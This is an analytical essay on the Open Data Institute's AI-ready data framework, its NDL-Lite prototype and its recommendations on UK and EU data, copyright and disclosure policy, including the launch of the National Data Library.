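AI-ready data is data published so that AI developers and AI systems can find, interpret and lawfully use it. *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) sets out 13 criteria for such data, based on earlier research, interviews with five experts and the ODI's own experience. Five criteria concern the dataset, which should follow recognised standards, use terms consistently, make gaps and imbalances visible, protect personal details and come in a suitable file format. Five concern the metadata, which should be readable by software, travel with the data, and give its technical details, origins and legal terms. Three concern the surrounding infrastructure, which should include a searchable portal, an API (a way for programs to request data directly) and a record of versions. In December 2025 the ODI added governance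 as a fourth part, including who is responsible for a dataset, whom to contact and how to get access.

The ODI recommends Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, for much of the metadata. A publisher adds a structured description that gives the dataset's title, licence and origin and explains what each column contains. For example, the publisher can explain that a column headed "rate" gives stop and searches per 1,000 people, so an agent doesn't have to guess. Croissant makes these descriptions uniform, but publishers are still responsible for their accuracy.

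The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a test. In a trial assessment, an entry on human insulin in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, fully met seven criteria and passed as AI-ready. Re-LAION-2B, part of the cleaned-up successor to LAION-5B, fully met eight but failed, mainly because its documentation was poor. Both verdicts may be right, but they don't show a publisher how many criteria are enough or which are essential. None of the 13 criteria directly covers whether the values in a dataset are correct.

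The Open Data Institute (2025) has used the framework in two projects. With the Estonian company Nortal, it examined ten cases in which British councils were exploring or piloting AI, in areas including social care, homelessness and traffic, to see how ready their data was. In the other, it assessed ten open datasets from around the world. Only one, a large collection of text called CommonCorpus, used a current metadata standard such as Croissant. The institute also noted that in 2023 the API for English prescribing data handled 6.3 million requests, compared with 300,000 manual downloads. This suggests demand for APIs, though a program may send thousands of requests to get what a person downloads in one file.

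Some experimental evidence suggests that better metadata makes datasets easier to find. Simperl's slides describe a test on 255 datasets from London's data portal. The right dataset came top of the search results about 20% more often with descriptions written by a language model than with the publishers' own. Publishers may therefore be able to use language models to fix some poor metadata cheaply. However, the quality of the descriptions depends on what information the model is given. In a second test, on European datasets, giving a model the column names as well as the title often made its descriptions read worse.

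### NDL-Lite

In 2026 the ODI applied these ideas to a prototype of the National Data Library, called NDL-Lite. By then the government had started turning data.gov.uk into the library, according to the Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library*. NDL-Lite holds 38 GB of open data from six public sources. Simperl's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* gives the total as over 100,000 files. Horton's *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (2026) calls them datasets, but a single dataset can consist of many files. The processing took four months, according to Sim's *UK's National Data Library Faces Data Quality Challenges in Early Trial*.

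The Open Data Institute's *NDL Core Data Pipeline* outlines how the prototype works. Software collects files from the sources, cleans them and converts them into consistent formats. It then computes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so a search for "burglary" could find a dataset whose title mentions only "theft from homes". An agent can connect to the prototype, search in this way and download what it finds.

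The ODI tried the prototype on practical tasks. In the most successful example, an agent combined official data on electric vehicle charging points with transcripts of parliamentary debates, and wrote a short report on business opportunities in rural charging in under a minute. Simperl doesn't say whether anyone who knows the charging business checked the report.

Crime data was hard to use. A search for crime statistics returned datasets that looked relevant, but many came from individual local authorities that had followed no common standard, so an agent could not combine them into a national picture. The Home Office had not updated one important dataset on data.gov.uk since 2018. A newer version existed, but the ODI couldn't get it through the API of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Horton reports that this made even basic tasks hard, such as following recorded crimes through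 to charges or convictions. Better metadata would have let an agent see which figures were local and that the Home Office figures were old, but it would not have produced comparable national statistics.

The ONS's economic datasets caused far less trouble. They also lacked attached metadata, which is a failure under the ODI's framework, but their clear titles and clean, standardised contents made them easy to find and use. This is a reason for a department with little money to fix titles and formats before adopting Croissant.

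The ODI's headline finding was that AI agents avoid government data. *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* says they often look elsewhere, and Horton mentions news articles and commercial databases as the alternatives. Neither the paper nor Horton nor Simperl says which agents the ODI tested, on how many tasks, or how often they avoided government data, so in these accounts the claim rests on the team's observations rather than a count.

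"Avoid" may also be the wrong word, because an agent looking for recent crime figures had no usable national dataset in the prototype. Searching the web was reasonable as long as the agent told the user where the numbers came from. It would not be difficult for the ODI to give several agents the same tasks, first with the original government files and then with the cleaned ones, and count how often they used each source and answered correctly.

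## Recommendations to governments and what followed

In July 2024, the month Labour came to power in Britain, the ODI published a white paper called *Building a better future with data and AI*. Artificial Lawyer's *ODI Targets GenAI’s Lack of Data Transparency* (2024) lists the paper's five requests to governments: ensure broad access to well-governed data, enforce data protection and labour rights, give people more say over data for AI, update intellectual property law, and increase transparency about the data behind high-risk models. The ODI explained its reasons in five articles written around the election.

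### The reasons for the five actions

The Open Data Institute's argument for access to data was mostly about competition. It reported that nearly 14% of the most popular websites were blocking Common Crawl's bot, often to protect their copyright and perhaps to sell their data privately. It feared a "data winter", in which only companies that already held large amounts of data or could afford licences would be able to train models. According to Research Live's *Reforms needed for UK to benefit from AI, says ODI*, the institute expected rising prices to exclude small businesses and academics. It asked the government to fund people who build and check good datasets, publish more public data and look for ways to open up private data.

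On data protection and labour, the Open Data Institute was more concerned about weak enforcement than about gaps in the law. Twelve national regulators, including Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, had warned that mass scraping of personal information could count as a reportable data breach, yet many developers seemed to assume they could use anything public. The same article covered workers because their rights were also being ignored and data protection law can help them. Gig workers already use it to obtain records of their jobs, pay and ratings. The institute wanted an independent Information Commissioner, a continuing right for people to request their own data, and action against bad practice in Britain's data-labelling firms.

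The Open Data Institute's *Empowering people to have more of a say* describes what happened when online communities were not consulted. Reddit users shut down forums in protest at the sale of their conversations to AI firms, and Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, blocked users who deleted their answers. The institute thought consent boxes would not solve this, because people click through them without knowing what they are agreeing to. It wanted controls that also covered prompts and feedback, and it wanted the public to help set the terms for using critical national datasets.

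The Open Data Institute's *Update our intellectual property regime to ensure AI models are trained fairly* opposes a single copyright rule for every kind of work. A musician's refusal to let AI firms train on a song does little harm to anyone else, whereas a licensing dispute could keep an important paper out of medical research. The institute proposed that collective management organisations, which already license works for many creators, negotiate with AI developers. It also wanted British rules to align with those of other countries. Its underlying worry was that people who earn nothing from producing knowledge will produce less of it, and that models will get worse as a result.

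The Open Data Institute (ODI) sought transparency for the same reasons that lay behind its audits. It wanted standardised documentation "akin to financial reporting" and asked the government to have its AI Safety Institute design mandatory reporting. It also supported a private member's bill in the House of Lords that would have required developers to report their training data to a new AI Authority, obtain informed consent when gathering data and undergo audits. The bill fell when the parliamentary session ended in May 2024.

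Limiting the white paper's request to "high-risk" models was probably a mistake. A general-purpose model may become high-risk only when somebody uses it to screen job applicants, long after the developer chose the data. An author whose novel is in the training set also has the same complaint whether or not the model is high-risk. The requests on access and copyright also conflict, because licences pay creators but make data expensive for the small firms the ODI wants to help. Collective bargaining reduces the cost of negotiating but not necessarily the price of the data.

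### The policy roadmap and the taxonomy

After the election, the Open Data Institute rewrote its advice as a policy roadmap and tied its requests to bills the new government had announced. It asked for a new open data strategy, regional data hubs, access to social media data for researchers, standards for auditing AI, and a National Data Library with open data as a key component. Labour rights, which had been in the white paper's second action, do not appear in the institute's summary of the roadmap.

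After its October 2024 event, the Open Data Institute called more specifically for the government's expected AI bill to give data as much prominence as models, with clear reporting for different types of AI data. It offered its Taxonomy of Data for AI as a starting point for defining those types.

A law needs distinctions like those in the taxonomy, because one that covered only "training data" might miss the test questions used to evaluate a model, the documents a chatbot looks up, and the prompts that users type. Different organisations hold these kinds of data, so their duties would need to differ. A council that gives a chatbot its housing policies can describe those documents, but not the data the developer used to train the model. However, the taxonomy is so broad that a duty to report on everything in it would have almost no limits.

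### Advice on the government as a data provider

The ODI based its next recommendations on its two experiments with government data, which support less than it claimed. It wanted the government to improve dataset descriptions and use Croissant. It also suggested tax incentives for companies that share data, requirements for publicly funded projects to open their data where appropriate, and possibly a levy on AI-generated content to pay for trusted sources of information. It wanted a ten-year National Data Infrastructure Roadmap to sustain investment.

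For sensitive data, the institute recommended Solid, a standard that lets people store their own data and decide who may use it. ODI co-founder Tim Berners-Lee started Solid, and the ODI had recently become its custodian. The ODI also co-chairs the group that develops Croissant. These connections don't make the advice wrong, but a government should compare Solid and Croissant with alternatives before adopting them.

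### Copyright and disclosure in Britain

By mid-October 2026, Britain had neither an AI bill nor a general duty for developers to disclose their training data.

In December 2024 the government consulted on letting developers train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out, and on transparency measures. The dispute spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then before Parliament. The 2025 Act did not change copyright law but required ministers to report on the subject. According to DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026), ministers published a progress statement in December 2025, and an economic impact assessment was due the following spring.

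The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published with that assessment in March 2026, dropped the opt-out as the preferred policy. Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation had opposed it. Most responses came from the creative industries and many repeated template letters, so they were not a representative sample. But some AI developers and researchers also disliked the proposal because they thought it was more restrictive than other countries' rules. The government decided to gather more evidence, leave the licensing market alone and work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data.

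Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training, and more than 10,000 people signed it. In August 2026 the government replied that it was still considering such a duty, what information creators would find useful, and what developers could reasonably provide. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when the government would publish its review of transparency and creators' control over their work (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

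The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said at that autumn's Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought this was overstated. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and if they use anything else, the usual risk is that its owner will sue them.

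Copyright owners can't sue over copying they don't know about, so Narayan's argument makes disclosure more important. But Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, argues that transparency rules alone will not resolve the copyright problem. Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of Stable Diffusion, then dropped that part of its case after accepting that it had no evidence the training took place in Britain. A full list of training works would have helped Getty only if British law also gave it a claim over training done abroad.

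Developers want more freedom to train AI models. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025) credits the American approach with sustaining the United States' lead in technology and urges Britain to avoid uncertain rules. Onward's *Permission to Learn* objects to compulsory licences and to what it calls "cumbersome transparency requirements". Rights holders want developers to ask permission and pay, and they see disclosure as the way to enforce that. The ODI's position is somewhere between the two. It would allow different rules for music and scientific papers, and would use standard formats to make disclosure less of a burden. This might satisfy developers who object to paperwork, but not those whose business depends on not paying for data.

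Disclosure also matters to people who own no copyright. The ICO's *Our response to UK Government's consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* notes that training material may include personal data. A review of how creators control their work could overlook the people whose data is used, which supports the ODI's view that rules on data belong in a general AI law. No such law looks close. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers backed a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or escape human control. The government rejected the bill, which dealt with models rather than data.

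### The European code and the duty to publish

The EU has gone further. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the content used to train them, wherever the training took place. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Commission also organised a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they are complying with the Act.

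The Open Data Institute commented on two drafts of the code. It wanted developers to describe their data in open, machine-readable formats such as Croissant, so that regulators and researchers could search the descriptions and compare models. Developers would state where the data came from, who owned the rights, what uses the licence allowed and which companies had labelled it. Under its proposal, small firms could give approximate figures. The institute also encouraged developers to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists which pages automated crawlers may visit.

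The public summary is much less detailed than this. The Commission's template asks developers to name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most heavily, and to describe other sources in general terms. A newspaper may find its website on the list, but a novelist can't tell whether her book was in a licensed collection. The template is designed for people to read, so comparing many models still takes manual work. The code asks for fuller documentation, but that goes to regulators and to companies building on the model. Blankvoort and colleagues could not find even the public summaries from the leading developers.

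The final code does commit its signatories to following robots.txt. That matches the ODI's advice, but robots.txt was already a common convention, and the ODI's comments alone are unlikely to have decided the matter. The commitment is also in tension with the ODI's other views. Robots.txt is an opt-out, and the institute's British article on copyright had quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calling opt-outs "an ineffective governance mechanism". Robots.txt can be useful, but it gives control to the website's operator, who may not have created the site's content. Sites that use it to block Common Crawl also contribute slightly to the "data winter" the ODI has warned about.

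The weakest part of the submission was the claim that systemic risks in AI lie largely in the data or the processes around it. The code also treats help with cyberattacks and loss of human control as systemic risks, and a regulator would learn little about either from a well-documented dataset.

### The National Data Library

The government has acted more on public data. Labour promised a National Data Library in its June 2024 manifesto, before the Open Data Institute (ODI) published its white paper. In August, the ODI submitted evidence for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. It recommended that the library start with three kinds of data: good public datasets, cultural heritage, and secure research environments, where approved researchers can analyse sensitive records. It warned that earlier schemes had failed because officials focused on making data available and paid too little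 attention to who would use it.

Matt Clifford's Action Plan appeared in January 2025. The Open Data Institute was pleased that its vision for the library "broadly aligns" with the plan, but criticised the plan's lack of detail on funding, public oversight, user involvement and formal standards for quality and provenance.

The library's funding came later. *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update the UK Government published in January, says the library has over £100 million, part of £1.9 billion for digital priorities. At the same time, the government issued guidelines for releasing government datasets for AI and announced five projects to test better data sharing, including one to target help with energy bills. In July, it disbanded the department that had received the money. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reports that this put ministers under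 pressure to clarify funding and strategy for AI and science.

The National Data Library launched in June 2026, as Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) reported. It is a redesign of data.gov.uk. According to *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), by October the team had published more than 70 pages explaining what popular datasets contain and how to get them, across seven themes such as transport and the environment. It had also removed over 60,000 broken links from the old directory, and was rebuilding the search and improving how the site collects metadata. It planned to improve access to APIs next.

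This work is useful, but it isn't yet the library the ODI asked for. The roadmap mentions AI only once, among long-term aims that the government has not committed to. Those aims also include covering data that isn't open. The current scope excludes hosting data and making departments follow common standards, and departments are free to ignore the January guidelines. The library therefore can't fix the incompatible local crime figures that held up the ODI's prototype.

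Ian Murray, then the responsible minister, described a more ambitious National Data Library in an interview with the writer James O'Malley, saying it would bring together all the government's datasets and new ones as well. O'Malley pointed out that the early years project launched alongside the library was technically separate, and his headline, *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, seems fair. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* had also proposed a more ambitious library, describing it as a chance to build data infrastructure that no other country has.

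It is hard to say how much of this is due to the ODI. The government received the ODI's evidence, and the department in charge had helped to fund its research, so officials probably knew its views well. But other organisations were advising them too. DARE UK, which promotes research with sensitive data, says it supported the evidence-gathering for the library. Neither the October roadmap nor the Government Digital Service's introduction to the library credits the ODI. The guidelines on AI datasets share an aim that the ODI had promoted since 2023, but this does not show that the ODI persuaded the government to adopt it.

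### Privacy, contributors and the cost of open data

The ODI accepts that the most valuable public data is about individuals and that people do not much trust organisations to handle it. Besides Solid, it recommends secure research environments, synthetic data, and federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without bringing the records together. These methods reduce the risk of a leak, but patients may still object to a company profiting from their records, so the ODI also wants public involvement.

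The government has at least consulted the public. For Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), researchers held ten online focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025. Participants strongly wanted to know who could access what data, and why. Consultation on this scale can inform policy, but the ODI had asked the government to explore giving the public some real control over decisions. Health data is going to a separate service, which the government plans to have fully working by December 2030, according to Computer Weekly.

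Contributors to open projects have a different problem because they have already given their work away. Someone who answers questions on a programming forum may not want their answers to train a product that replaces the forum. Tools that let contributors refuse AI training would give them some control, but the ODI cites a warning from Creative Commons, the organisation behind many open licences, that widespread refusals could be a net loss for everyone who relies on shared material. Researchers, for example, use the same web archives as AI companies to study subjects such as censorship.

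Someone also has to maintain open data, and free access does not oblige AI companies to help pay for it. The ODI's most direct proposal for funding this work is a levy on AI-generated content, but it offered the levy as one possibility and did not say who would collect it or at what rate. The government's March 2026 overview of its copyright policy does not mention a levy.
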